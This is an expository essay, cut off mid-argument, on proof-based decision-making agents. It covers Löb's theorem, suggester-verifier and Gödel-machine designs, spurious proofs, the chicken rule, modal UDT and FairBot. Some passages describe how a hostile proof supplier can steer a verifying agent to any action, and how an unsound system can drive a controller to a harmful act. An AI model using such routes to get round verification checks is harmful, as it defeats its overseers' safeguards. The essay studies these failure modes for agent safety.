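# Should a proof that an action is safe or good settle what an agent does?

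## Agents that act when they find a proof

A proof-based agent takes an action only after it has found a proof of some stated claim about that action. The agent may be a person, such as an engineer who approves a design only when a derivation shows that it will hold, but in most of the literature it is a computer program. Logicians and decision theorists study such agents because a proof is the strongest assurance that reasoning can give, and because it is hard to say when a proof is enough to act on.

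Suppose a program controls the relief valve on a pressurised tank, and a second program gives it a proof of the sentence "if the valve opens, the pressure stays below the limit for the next hour". The controller checks every line and finds no error, but the proof doesn't settle whether it should open the valve. The *specification*, the formal statement of what counts as safe, covers only pressure, so opening the valve could still flood the factory floor. Slowing the pump might lower the pressure with fewer drawbacks. The axioms might describe a newer valve than the one on the tank. And in standard logic an "if" sentence is true whenever its first part is false, so the proved sentence might be true only because the valve will stay shut.

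### Proof, truth and provability

A *formal system* is a fixed set of axioms and inference rules. A proof in it is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of the rules, so a computer can check a proof mechanically. Two systems come up often in work on proof-based agents. Peano arithmetic (PA) is the usual set of axioms for the natural numbers, and ZFC is the usual set of axioms for set theory. Because numbers can encode computer programs and the steps of their runs, PA also has sentences about what a given program will output, including the program that is making the choice.

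A system is *consistent* if it never proves a contradiction, and *sound* if all its theorems are true. Every sound system is consistent, but a consistent system can have false theorems. An agent that acts on theorems needs soundness, at least for the kind of sentence it acts on, because a false theorem about a valve can cause damage even if the system is consistent.

Proofs can be encoded in the same way as programs, so a system can contain sentences about its own theorems. □P means "P is provable in the system under discussion". If P is a claim about valves, □P is a claim about lists of symbols, namely that some valid list ends in P. Two theorems about how □P relates to P apply to any system T that includes PA and whose axioms a machine can recognise. T ⊢ P means "T proves P", T ⊬ P means "T does not prove P", and ⊥ is a fixed contradiction such as 0 = 1.

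Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is that no consistent system of this kind proves its own consistency:

If T is consistent, then T ⊬ ¬□⊥.

Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, is that if a system proves "if P is provable, then P", it already proves P:

If T ⊢ □P → P, then T ⊢ P.

Löb's theorem shows that T proves □P → P only when P is already a theorem of T, in which case the implication adds nothing. This is surprising because □P → P means only that P is true if T proves it. Anyone who relies on T believes this for every P, whether true, false or undecided, and would expect T to prove it. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case where P is ⊥. The sentence □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥, the claim that T is consistent, so if T proved its own consistency, it would also prove ⊥. Löb's theorem causes trouble for an agent that has to rely on proofs it has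 not checked itself, such as those of a successor.

Gödel's theorem also gives an example of a system that is consistent but unsound. PA does not prove its own consistency, so adding the axiom "PA is inconsistent" to PA produces no contradiction, even though the axiom is false. An agent reasoning in the enlarged system would accept at least one false statement and would never derive a contradiction that could reveal the error.

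### What "if" means in a proof about an action

In formal systems, "if A then B" is the *material conditional*, which means "not A, or B". It is false only when A is true and B is false, so whenever A is false, it is true regardless of B. Suppose the controller keeps the valve shut. Then "if the valve opens, the pressure stays below the limit" and "if the valve opens, the pressure exceeds the limit" are both true.

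Someone deciding whether to open the valve wants a *counterfactual*, a statement of what would happen if the valve opened, whether or not it does. The two sentences about the pressure contradict each other when read as counterfactuals, and the choice depends on which one is right.

The two readings agree about the action that the agent goes on to take. If the valve opens, the material conditional is true only if the pressure stays low. So if an agent reasons in a sound system, proves "if I open the valve, the pressure stays low" and then opens the valve, the pressure will stay low. The problem arises with actions that the agent does not take, and an agent that compares its options has to use conditionals about actions it will end up rejecting. Such a conditional can have a *spurious proof*, which is a valid proof that works only because the action never happens.

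### Three licences

Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, considers a machine that reasons within a formal system and is "licensed" to perform an action once it has verified a certain sentence. A *licence* here is the sentence that an agent's own rule requires it to prove before it takes an action. Equally rigorous proofs can differ greatly in what they justify, because they can be proofs of different licences. Three forms of licence recur.

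| Licence | What the agent must prove | What it may then do |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Goal | "If I do a, goal G is achieved" | Take any action a that has such a proof |
| (b) Fallback | "The expected utility of a is at least that of the fallback action" | Take any action a that has such a proof; failing that, take the fallback |
| (c) Ranking | A utility for each available action | Take the action with the highest proved utility |

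The *fallback action* is what the agent does when it finds no acceptable proof. An action's expected utility is the average value of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities.

A goal licence suits aims that an agent either meets or misses. It treats all actions that meet the aim as equally good and ignores any downsides that fall outside G. The agent takes the first action it finds a proof for, so its search order can matter as much as the proofs.

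*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a proof-based version of updateless decision theory (UDT). In UDT, an agent selects a whole policy, a rule from observations to actions, by asking what follows if its decision algorithm outputs that policy. The proof-based agent has a list of possible outcomes sorted from best to worst. Starting with the best outcome, it searches for a policy for which Peano Arithmetic (PA) proves "if my algorithm selects this policy, the outcome is this one", and it adopts the first one it finds. If it finds none, it moves to the next outcome. If it finds none for any outcome on the list, it adopts the first policy in a fixed alphabetical order.

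They apply the procedure to a blackmail case. A researcher can predict what the agent will do from its source code. The researcher can release a virus that will cost the agent $150 million unless it pays $100 million, but is risk-averse and will release the virus only when confident that the agent will pay. The possible outcomes, in millions of dollars, are 0, −100 and −150. The agent first looks for a proof that some action leads to 0. There is no such proof for paying, since an agent that would pay gets blackmailed, but there is one for refusing, since the researcher foresees the refusal and doesn't release the virus. The agent therefore refuses, without having to consider whether losing 100 is better than losing 150.

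Each proof in this search concerns one policy and one outcome, and the comparison comes from the order of the sorted list. Soares and Fallenstein offer the algorithm as a definition of the best choice, not as software, because running it would require a way to tell, for every sentence, whether a proof exists. They also doubt that logical implication is the right way to formalize a counterfactual.

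With a ranking licence, the sentence the agent proves compares its possible actions. Vladimir Nesov gives an example in *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010), a post on decision theory that uses Newcomb's problem. A predictor puts $1,000,000 in a box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and leaves the box empty if it expects the agent to also take a second box, which contains $1,000. Nesov writes this set-up as a short program whose output is the agent's winnings. The agent outputs 1 to take one box and 2 to take both. It looks for a proof that if it outputs 1, the winnings are 1,000,000, and if it outputs 2, the winnings are 1,000. Nesov calls such a sentence a "moral argument" for outputting 1, and an agent that finds the proof takes one box.

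Since the agent takes one box, it does not output 2, so the second half of the sentence is true only because it is a material conditional with a false "if" clause. Nesov points this out but does not regard it as a defect, because the half about the chosen action has real content and the agent normally cannot prove in advance which half has the false "if" clause. The ranking still depends on both halves. A ranking licence therefore requires more proofs than the other two, one for each action, and relies more on conditionals about actions that do not happen.

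The fallback licence is intermediate between the two. It depends on comparing an action with the fallback, which does not require assigning a value to either. But passing this comparison does not show that the action is safe in any absolute sense. If the fallback is to do nothing and that would be a disaster, an action that leads to a slightly smaller disaster still passes.

### The suggester-verifier design

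Fallenstein and Soares (2014) give the fullest account of an agent built on the fallback licence, in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*. The agent may rewrite its own code and seeks assurance before it does. In their simplified setting, it makes one observation and chooses one action. The action determines both what the agent does to the outside world and what state its own program is in afterwards, so a decision to rewrite itself or leave itself unchanged gets no special treatment.

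The agent has a definition of a function EU, which assigns an expected utility between 0 and 1 to each pair of an observation o and an action a. EU encodes nearly all of the agent's beliefs about its environment. The agent never needs to compute EU, because a definition in the language of set theory is enough to prove things about it. The agent also has a fallback policy, which gives a default action for each observation, and a component called the *suggester*, which tries to improve on the default. The agent makes each decision as follows.

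1. The agent makes its observation o.
2. The suggester returns either an error or a pair: an action a, and a purported proof in a formal system T, such as ZFC, that EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, fallback).
3. The agent checks the proof mechanically.
4. If the proof is valid, the agent takes a. If it is invalid, or if the suggester returned an error, the agent takes the fallback action.

The argument for safety is that the agent takes either the fallback action or an action that T proves is at least as good. Anyone who believes that T's theorems are true must therefore believe that the agent never does worse than its fallback, as measured by EU.

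The design lets the agent use the suggester's intelligence without having to trust it. Finding a good action and a proof about it may take great ingenuity, and whoever builds the agent may not understand how the suggester does it, but checking the proof takes no ingenuity. Fallenstein and Soares relate this division to Ben Goertzel's goal of an artificial general intelligence that is "probably beneficial and almost certainly not destructive". The suggester is responsible for making the agent beneficial, while the proof check and a fallback such as "do nothing" keep it from being destructive. Under this rule, a hostile suggester cannot make the agent do worse than the fallback, but it can choose which of the permitted actions the agent takes and withhold the good ones indefinitely.

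It matters here that EU takes the action as an input. The value EU(o, a) exists for actions that the agent will never take, so the comparison does not collapse into a material conditional with a false "if" clause. Soares (2014), in *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, makes the counterfactual explicit. A causal graph is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, and the notation do(A := a) stands for an intervention, which sets the agent's action to a while cutting it off from its usual causes. The sentence to prove becomes

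E[U | O = o, do(A := a)] ≥ E[U | O = o, do(A := fallback)],

that is, the expected utility of intervening to make the action a is at least that of intervening to make it the fallback. Everything then depends on the graph being a good description of the agent's surroundings, and the proof cannot vouch for that.

Fallenstein and Soares concede that an agent that reasons about its environment by formal logic is unrealistic. They defend the model by arguing that logic is the natural tool for reasoning about source code, even if it is a poor one for reasoning about the physical world. They also expect many of the same difficulties to reappear in agents that do not use formal proofs. The first defence is stronger, because a successor program is a mathematical object in a way that a physical thing, such as a tank of water, is not.

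### The Gödel machine

The suggester-verifier design descends from one in Schmidhuber (2003), *Gödel Machines*, which describes a program that may rewrite any part of its own code as soon as it has proved that the rewrite is useful. The program starts with a problem-solver, which can be any learning algorithm, even a poor one, and a proof searcher that runs alongside it. The searcher works from axioms that describe the hardware, the initial program, what is known about the environment, the rules of probability and the machine's utility function.

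The searcher generates pairs, each containing a candidate program, called *switchprog*, and a proof. It looks for a proof of what Schmidhuber calls the *target theorem*, which states that switching to switchprog at a specified time yields higher utility than continuing with the present code. The theorem specifies a time because checking the proof and preparing the switch take time, and the machine does not switch if that time has passed. If the searcher finds a proof soon enough, the machine changes one bit, the switchbit, from 0 to 1 and runs switchprog, which may overwrite everything, including the proof searcher. The theorem compares the machine's state with the switchbit at 1 and the same state with the switchbit at 0, one of which will not occur. Like the do-notation, this substitution gives a definite meaning to the option not taken.

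These proofs can be simple. The machine only has to show which utility is greater, without calculating either, and Schmidhuber suggests that it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the brief time the change takes. He also allows a relaxed target theorem, with ≥ in place of >, so that the machine rewrites itself once it has proved that the change will not make things worse. His example is an agent with an empty fridge at eight in the evening, half an hour before the shops close. It has no time to work out the best route, but it can still prove that it should set off now, and it can plan the route later.

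If the machine leaves its code as it is, it keeps searching and might later find something better. The value of not switching therefore includes every alternative that the machine would find if it waited, which makes the test stricter than a comparison with doing nothing. Schmidhuber concludes from this, in a "global optimality" theorem, that any switch the machine makes has higher utility than waiting for a later one, assuming that the underlying formal system is consistent. Consistency is too weak an assumption for that conclusion, because a consistent system can prove a false sentence, and nothing in the argument rules out that the target theorem is false. The argument needs the system to be sound, at least about target theorems. Even then, as Schmidhuber acknowledges, the switch is optimal only relative to what the machine can prove, since the machine must pass over improvements whose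 value it cannot establish.

Fallenstein and Soares describe the Gödel machine as a suggester-verifier whose fallback policy is to become another suggester-verifier. They count doing nothing as rewriting oneself into an identical program. On this description, the Gödel machine differs from the simpler agent mainly in that it compares an action with its own future efforts instead of a fixed default.

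### A correct proof and a poor choice

Suppose the tank's controller has a fallback licence. Its fallback is to leave everything as it is, which has an expected utility of 0.5. It could instead open the relief valve a quarter turn (action b) or slow the pump (action c). The true expected utility of b is also exactly 0.5, because the lower risk of an accident just balances the water lost. The true expected utility of c is 0.9. A proof about c would have to cover how the pump's motor behaves, and the suggester does not finish one before the controller must act. A proof about b is short, and the suggester returns b with a valid proof that EU(b) ≥ 0.5.

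The controller checks the proof, accepts it and opens the valve, following its rule. The formal system is sound and the theorem is true, so the controller does at least as well as its fallback, as promised. The choice was still poor, because the proof showed only that b was at least as good as the fallback, and acting on it gave up 0.4 of the 0.9 available.

Stricter rules would not improve the controller's result. If the licence required b to be strictly better than the fallback, there would be no proof, because the two are tied, and the controller would leave the tank alone and get 0.5 again. (Soares words the condition as "more expected utility" but writes it with ≥; in this example the two versions treat b differently but give the same total.) A Gödel machine would hold off from b if waiting would have brought it a proof about c in time to use. Here no such proof comes in time, so c adds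 nothing to the value of waiting and the machine does no better. A ranking licence needs a utility for c and has none. The controller could rank only the actions for which it has a value, but that would exclude c and leave a tie at 0.5.

The controller made two mistakes. It treated a proof about b as reason enough to do b, although the theorem didn't rule out a better action. It also treated the lack of a proof about c as reason enough not to do c, although the proof was missing only because it was too long to find in the time available. Any rule of this kind therefore raises two questions. The first is whether a proof is *sufficient* for acting, so that an agent with a correct proof may go ahead without further inquiry. The second is whether a proof is *necessary*, so that an agent without one should refrain.

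An agent can treat a proof as necessary for action, sufficient for it, or both. A cautious agent might consider only actions it has proved safe and then choose among them by judgement, which makes a proof necessary but not sufficient. Another agent might act on any proof it happens to find and on its best estimates the rest of the time, which makes a proof sufficient but not necessary. The suggester-verifier design treats a proof as both, except that its fallback action needs only the trivial proof that it is as good as itself. Fallenstein and Soares favour "do nothing" as the fallback because it is "at least unlikely to destroy the world", which is a judgement of probability, so even an agent that requires proofs for everything else has a default that somebody chose without one.

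Researchers who build self-improving programs have mostly given up the requirement of a proof. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026), which Schmidhuber co-authored, describes recent coding agents that edit their own code and favour the versions that score well on software-engineering benchmarks, on the assumption that those versions will go on to make good modifications. The paper finds that an agent's score is an unreliable guide to how much it can go on to improve itself. An agent that acts without proofs can consider options like c, but errors in the measure it uses to judge them can lead it to choose badly.

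## Proofs that hold only because the action is not taken

Some proofs are spurious, so before an agent relies on a proved conditional about an action, it should check whether the conditional would still hold if it took the action. If the proof system is sound, only conditionals about actions the agent rejects can fail this check, but such a conditional may be why the agent rejects the action.

### Why the agent can rely on the conditional it acts on

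Vladimir Slepnev, a programmer who works on decision theory, gave a simple model of an agent that compares its actions by proof. Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, treats the world as a program that calls the agent and returns a utility. Both programs are deterministic, and the agent can read the source code of both. Write A for the agent's output and U for the world's. The agent searches through all proofs up to a fixed length for theorems of the form

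A = a → U = u,

and takes the action that appears with the highest u. In Newcomb's problem it proves, from the world's code alone, the same two conditionals as Nesov's agent (1,000,000 for one box and 1,000 for both), and takes one box. By acting on the first theorem it makes the "if" clause true, so in a sound system the promised utility must follow.

Nesov, in *Controlling Constant Programs*, explains why the other theorems don't turn into nonsense. Suppose the agent proved two different utilities for taking both boxes, say 1,000 and 2,000. It could then prove that taking both boxes implies a contradiction, and therefore that it implies any utility at all, including ten million. The agent would take both boxes, fail to get ten million, and so have a false theorem. In a sound system this can't happen, so the agent finds at most one utility for each action, and it can't tell which of its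 conditionals are empty. (The argument doesn't cover proofs so close to the length limit that the agent has no room to extend them.)

None of this shows that the conditionals about rejected actions are accurate. A commenter on Slepnev's 2010 post gave an example in which action 1 yields a utility of 1,000 and action 2 yields 5. The agent consults a module that assigns probabilities to logical statements, and the module assigns 99% to each of "action 1 implies a utility of 1" and "action 2 implies a utility of 5". The agent takes action 2 and gets 5. Both statements are now true, the first because the agent did not take action 1. True conditionals can therefore lead an agent to the worse action, even when every conditional has a proof.

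### The five-and-ten problem

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the difficulties that face agents who are part of the world they reason about, describe an agent that can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about the money. The world program returns whatever the agent takes. The agent spends a long time looking for a proof of some sentence of the form

(A = 5 → U = x) ∧ (A = 10 → U = y), with x greater than y,

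where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds one, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10 by default. One would expect the search to fail, since the 10 is worth more.

Let P be the sentence "if I take 5, I get 5; if I take 10, I get 0", or in symbols

(A = 5 → U = 5) ∧ (A = 10 → U = 0).

PA can reason about the agent's source code as follows.

1. Suppose that P is provable.
2. Then the agent finds a proof of P. Since 5 is greater than 0, it takes the 5, so A = 5.
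3. The world returns what the agent takes, so U = 5, and the first half of P is true.
4. The agent takes only one bill, so "A = 10" is false, which makes the second half of P true.
5. Therefore P is true.

These steps prove □P → P, so PA proves P by Löb's theorem. The agent finds the proof and takes the 5.

This involves no logical error, and P is true. PA also proves the sensible sentence, with 10 in place of 0, directly from the world's code. The two theorems are compatible because together they imply only that the agent does not take the 10, which is correct. A longer search doesn't help, since it only makes it more certain that the agent finds P. The agent does get the $5 stated in P, but it turned down the 10 because of a conditional that is true only because it did so.

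Step 2 assumes that the agent finds a proof of P if one exists, which depends on the length and order of its search. □P means that P has a proof of some length, possibly enormous, but a real search has to stop somewhere. With a limit on proof length, the derivation needs a version of Löb's theorem for short proofs. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) supplies one. Let □ₖP mean "P has a proof of at most k characters", and let p(k) be a statement about the number k. Roughly, if a system proves that □ₖp(k) → p(k) for every k, then it proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. The length of the proof of p(k) grows only with the number of digits in k, so for large k the proof easily fits within k characters. An agent with a large enough limit will therefore find its spurious proof.

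Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated" with the order of the search. Their agent looks only for proofs that favour the 5, so no proof in favour of the 10 can stop the search first. Suppose instead that the agent tries short proofs first and acts on the first one that assigns a utility to each bill. It then takes the 10, because the genuine proof only requires reading off what the world program does. But a spurious proof can also be short, and it hardly grows when the world becomes harder to predict, because it doesn't require working out how the world would respond to the rejected action. Replacing the world program with a convoluted equivalent can therefore make the spurious proof the shorter of the two.

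Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, derives the problem for an agent that proves a utility for each action separately, and marks the steps that depend on search order. The problem comes from how much the agent knows about its own search. The agent has to know, for instance, that if there is a proof of "A = 10 → U = 0", it will find that proof before any proof of a different utility for taking the 10. Such steps can't be available for every search order, because the agent could then prove by the same route that it takes the 10, and PA would be inconsistent.

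A parable about a self-driving car makes the same point with less mathematics. The fast route would get the car to its destination at 1 p.m. and the slow route at 2 p.m. The car lists every sentence that assigns an arrival time to each route, shuffles the list, and searches for a proof of each sentence in turn, considering proofs of up to a million characters. It acts on the first sentence it can prove. The shuffled list happens to begin with "if I take the slow route, I arrive at 2; if I take the fast route, I arrive at 3". A proof of that sentence would send the car down the slow route, which would make the sentence true. By the bounded form of Löb's theorem, such a proof therefore exists, and the car arrives at 2. If the correct sentence had come first, the car would have proved it from the road map and arrived at 1.

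Readers of the parable objected that nobody would build a car this way, since it could just estimate each route's time from distance and traffic. That is a good answer for most trips. But the designers might still want the car to reason about its own program, because the program affects the journey. For example, a car that takes right turns slowly should prefer routes with few right turns.

### Valid proofs from an untrusted source

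In Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), the agent gets its proof from another program. If it receives a valid proof that some action a yields utility u and that every other action yields at most u, it takes a. If the proof is invalid, it decides for itself what to do. Action 1 yields utility 5, and any other action yields 10.

Slepnev writes the other program so that it searches for a proof of the sentence X, "if the agent takes action 1, the utility is 5, and if it does not, the utility is at most 5". Suppose X is provable. The program finds the proof and passes it to the agent, which checks it and takes action 1, and the utility is 5. The first half of X is then true, and so is the second half, since its "if" clause is false. This shows that X follows from its own provability, so by Löb's theorem X is provable. The agent therefore gets 5 instead of 10,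 although it required a proof that no other action does better and the proof it received is valid.

The suggester-verifier agent of Fallenstein and Soares also accepts proofs from a source it does not trust, but a hostile suggester can't make it do worse than its fallback. This is because the agent checks a comparison between two values of a function that takes the action as an input, whereas Slepnev's agent checks conditionals about its own output. Slepnev concludes that whoever supplies valid proofs to an agent like his can make it choose any action.

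A spurious proof can arise without a malicious source. Slepnev adds a long computation to the branch of the world program that returns 10. The genuine proof now has to work through the computation, while the spurious proof can skip that branch and stays about the same length. A searcher that tries to save time by starting with the actions that seem likely to have short proofs may therefore find the spurious proof first. If the slow branch returns 0 instead of 10, the same searcher may pick the right action because of a spurious proof. Good test results would therefore not show that an agent's proofs are about the consequences of its actions.

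### The chicken rule

A spurious conditional about an action follows from the theorem that the agent does not take that action. Nesov proposed a rule to prevent the agent's formal system from proving such theorems. Before considering any consequences, the agent checks whether the system proves "I do not take a" for some action a. If so, it takes a immediately. Taking a would make the theorem false, so a sound system can't prove that the agent will reject any particular action, and the agent never has to act on the rule. Decision theorists call this rule "playing chicken with the universe", or the chicken rule.

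In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Slepnev (2011) gives the agent an imaginary device that can determine, for any sentence, whether a formal system S proves it. No computer program can do this in general. The agent then follows three steps.

1. If S proves A ≠ a for some action a, take a.
2. For each action a, find a utility u such that S proves A = a → U = u. If some action has no such proof, give up.
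3. Take the action with the highest u.

In Newcomb's problem, S proves the two correct conditionals from the world's code. Suppose it also proved a wrong one, for example that taking one box yields 42. Taking one box would then imply both 42 and 1,000,000, so S would prove that the agent does not take one box. Step 1 would then make the agent take one box, so that theorem would be false. Therefore, if S is sound, step 2 finds only the correct utilities and the agent takes one box. The oracle also removes the limit on proof length, which Slepnev calls a "magic constant" because nothing in the world program determines what it should be.

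The rule has drawbacks even for an agent with an oracle. Benson-Tilsen objects that the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge, and doubts that an agent able to edit its own code would keep the rule. The rule is also hard to adapt for agents that use probabilities. The obvious version is to take any action with probability 0, but in one framework for assigning probabilities to logical sentences, this may only raise the action's probability to an infinitesimal, which is smaller than any ordinary positive number.

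The dependence on soundness is more worrying for an agent that wants proofs for safety. Suppose the tank's controller has a false axiom about its own program and uses it to prove that it never vents steam into the control room. The chicken rule then makes it do so. The rule never applies in a sound system, but in an unsound one it can make the agent take actions it has proved it won't take.

### Searching from the best outcome down

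Slepnev's 2010 agent has no chicken rule, but it doesn't fail the five-and-ten problem in the way Demski and Garrabrant's agent does. It finishes its proof search before acting, then takes the action with the highest utility it has found. If it proved that it does not take the 10, it could also prove "if I take the 10, I get a trillion", and it would then take the 10. So, unless the proofs are close to the length limit, its preference for high utilities has the same effect as the chicken rule.

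Benson-Tilsen analyzes such proofs in general for an agent with an oracle for provability. For each action, the agent checks the possible utilities in a fixed order and records the first one it can prove. It then takes the action with the highest recorded utility. The utility depends only on the action, and the agent can prove what utility each action brings. Benson-Tilsen shows that the agent always records either the true utility or the one it checks first. If it can prove a wrong utility for an action, it can prove that it does not take that action. Every utility is then provable for that action, so the agent records the one it checks first.

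The agent's choice therefore depends only on the true utilities and on the first value in each list. In the five-and-ten problem, suppose the first value the agent checks is 5 for the 5 and 0 for the 10. If PA proved that the agent does not take the 10, the agent would record 0 for the 10 and 5 for the 5, and would not take the 10. By Löb's theorem, PA does prove this, and the agent takes the 5. More generally, if ties go to the 10, the agent takes the 5 whenever the first value it checks for the 10 is lower than both 5 and the first value it checks for the 5.

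Benson-Tilsen then asks which search order guarantees the best available result when the agent starts out knowing only its actions and the possible outcomes. The only one that does starts with the best conceivable outcome for every action. If the agent proved that it rejects some action, it would record the best conceivable outcome for that action and then choose an action because of a false conditional, which soundness rules out. The chicken rule works in the same way, so Benson-Tilsen concludes that such agents must play chicken to guarantee the best available result. The theorem covers only agents with an oracle and a search order they know, and Benson-Tilsen describes it as "some small evidence" that agents who know every logical consequence of their beliefs must limit their self-knowledge.

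### Modal updateless decision theory

Soares and Fallenstein's proof-based agent, which refuses to pay the blackmailer, already searches for proofs from the best outcome down. Modal updateless decision theory (modal UDT) is a version of that agent in provability logic, the modal logic in which □ means "it is provable that".

An agent like this seems to need an oracle, but Fallenstein (2015), in *From halting oracles to modal logic*, shows how to calculate what it would do without one. Take a world that pays 10 for action a₁ and 5 for action a₂. The agent takes a₁ if it is provable that a₁ implies a utility of 10, and otherwise it takes a₂. Let p stand for "the agent takes a₁" and q for "the utility is 10". The two programs give the equations

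p ↔ □(p → q) and q ↔ p.

Substituting p for q gives p ↔ □(p → p). Since p → p is a logical truth, it is provable, and the agent takes a₁. The same method works with more actions and outcomes. If every mention of the agent's choice on the right-hand side of its equation is inside a □, a theorem of provability logic guarantees a solution, and all solutions are provably equivalent. Fallenstein expects that a computer could find the solution and work out whether it is true.

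According to Fallenstein's *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* (2015), modal UDT does at least as well as any other decision theory in the same logical framework on problems where the outcome provably depends only on the action and not on the reasoning behind it. This requires that modal UDT's proof system can prove which action the other theory takes and what outcome it gets. If the system proves that the other theory takes action a and gets outcome o, it also proves that modal UDT would get o by taking a. The search therefore stops at o at the latest. If it stops earlier, it has found a better outcome, which modal UDT gets if the system is sound.

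A designer still has to choose the proof system. PA can be too weak to prove what the actions lead to, and any axiom the designer adds to strengthen it has to be true. Modal UDT also chooses badly in some problems where the outcome depends on what others can prove about the agent.

### Leaving the agent out of the proof

The agent could also avoid referring to itself, which might seem simpler. For each action, it could replace every call to the agent in the world program with that action and work out the utility. A proof about the altered program can't rely on what the agent will choose. Benson-Tilsen grants that this gives the right answer in worlds where only the action matters.

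It can fail when something else in the world tracks the agent's choice. *Controlling Constant Programs* includes a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor is a separate program, with different code from the agent's but the same output. If the agent compares its options by changing only its own action in the world program, taking both boxes looks better by 1,000 whatever the predictor has done. So it takes both, and because the predictor's output matches, the box that could have held 1,000,000 is empty and the agent gets only 1,000. To avoid this, the agent has to prove that the two programs agree, which means reasoning about its own code again.

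A person who checks proofs can still use a test suggested by a commenter on Slepnev's 2011 post, which treats a conditional as genuine if it has a proof that uses no facts about the agent. Such a proof works for every possible agent, including one that takes the action, so it can't be spurious. A proof about the tank passes if it uses only facts about the valve, the pipes and the gas, and fails if it relies on a line about what the controller will decide. But the test also rejects some legitimate proofs, such as the proof that a predictor's program agrees with the agent's.

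The same commenter proposed a test that counts a conditional as spurious if its shortest proof either refutes the "if" clause or proves the "then" clause outright. Slepnev replied that he could defeat such a test by adjusting the formal system to make some proofs longer than others.

### Occasional random action

Agents that use probabilities instead of proofs have a similar problem. The probability of outcome B given action A is

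P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A),

and if the agent is certain that it won't take A, this is 0/0. A little uncertainty makes the fraction well defined, but not necessarily sensible. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that is confident it always goes left. It would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, in which case it would be insane and much else would go wrong. It therefore expects going right to be a disaster, and goes left, without having considered what lies on the right-hand path.

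The usual remedy is ε-exploration, in which the agent takes each action a small fraction of the time and learns from the results. It works only if the agent can't predict when it is about to explore. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that an agent that is too sure which action it will take should take a different one, which is close to a chicken rule for probabilities.

Exploration shows an agent what happens when it takes an action unexpectedly, which can differ from what happens when it takes the same action predictably. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an applicant for a security guard job whose interviewer can read the applicant's source code. A rare, random theft might go unpunished, because the interviewer can't foresee it and may not hold a single anomaly against the guard. An applicant who learns from such thefts that stealing pays, and plans to steal, won't get the job. Exploration also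 requires the agent to try the actions it is unsure about. If proofs are required because one of those actions might flood the factory, trying each of them occasionally risks causing the flood.

One of Slepnev's readers proposed that the agent's proofs assume every agent has a small chance of being replaced by a program that acts at random. The agent itself would never act at random. Slepnev doubted that this would work unless all copies of the agent in a problem were replaced together, and he thought that assumption was too strong.

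### Programs that cooperate because of a proof

A self-fulfilling proof can also help the agents that find it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In Critch's version, each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. In another version, the players are programs that can read each other's source code before they choose. A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself can do well against a copy, but one extra comment in the other program's code ends the cooperation.

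In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues use provability logic to build agents that cooperate without needing identical code and never cooperate with an opponent that defects. No computer could run those agents, because they can draw on proofs of any length. Critch's FairBot, a version that a computer could run, looks for a proof of fewer than k characters that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

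Two FairBots with the same k cooperate with each other if k is large enough. Critch reports putting the question to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, all of whom got it wrong at first. Each program seems to be waiting for the other, so one might expect both searches to run out and both programs to defect. Let p(k) be the statement that FairBot cooperates with its copy when the limit is k. If p(k) has a short enough proof, FairBot finds it and cooperates, which makes p(k) true. A formal system can prove this implication, □ₖp(k) → p(k), for every k from FairBot's code. By the bounded form of Löb's theorem, p(k) then holds for every large enough k.

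Critch extends the result to pairs of programs with different code. Each program must be "fair", meaning that it cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and each must search far enough, allowing for the length of the other's code. FairBot also can't be exploited, because if its opponent will defect, a sound system has no proof that the opponent will cooperate, so FairBot defects too.

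The reasoning has the same form as in the five-and-ten problem, but FairBot acts on a plain statement about what its opponent will do, and the opponent does it. FairBot's choice does not depend on a conditional about an action it rejects.

For the same reason, FairBot does not check whether defecting would score higher. Against a program that always cooperates, it finds a proof of cooperation and cooperates, so it gets 2 when it could have got 3 by defecting. The argument from Löb's theorem also works for defection. If a programmer swaps "cooperate" and "defect" in FairBot's code, the new program cooperates by default and defects when it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Two copies with a large enough k find the proofs and defect, and each gets 1 instead of the 2 it would have got if neither had found a proof.

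## Proofs that an action is bad, and good actions that cannot be proved good

An agent that takes an action because of a proof that it is good finds out whether the proof was right, but a proof that an action is bad goes untested because the agent avoids the action. *FixDT*, an essay on agents whose beliefs influence the world, describes a similar problem in groups that make decisions by letting traders bet on how each option would turn out. If a trader bets heavily enough that one option would be a disaster, the group avoids it, the trader gets the money back, and nobody learns whether the bet was right.

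The chicken rule and the search from the best outcome down both prevent an agent from rejecting an action merely because it has proved that it will reject it, but they don't prevent every misleading proof that an action is bad. The known exceptions are cases where an action is good only if the agent's formal system is consistent, which the system can't prove. The agent proves that such an action is bad, although one would expect it to have no proof either way and to pass the action up out of caution.

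### A payoff that depends on consistency

*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives a short example. Action 1 pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not. Action 2 pays 5. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves

A = 1 → U = 10,

and otherwise takes action 2. PA is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe, so a program that simply outputs 1 gets 10. This agent gets 5, because PA proves A = 1 → U = 0.

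To see why, let T be PA with the extra axiom "A = 1 and U ≠ 0". T can reason as follows.

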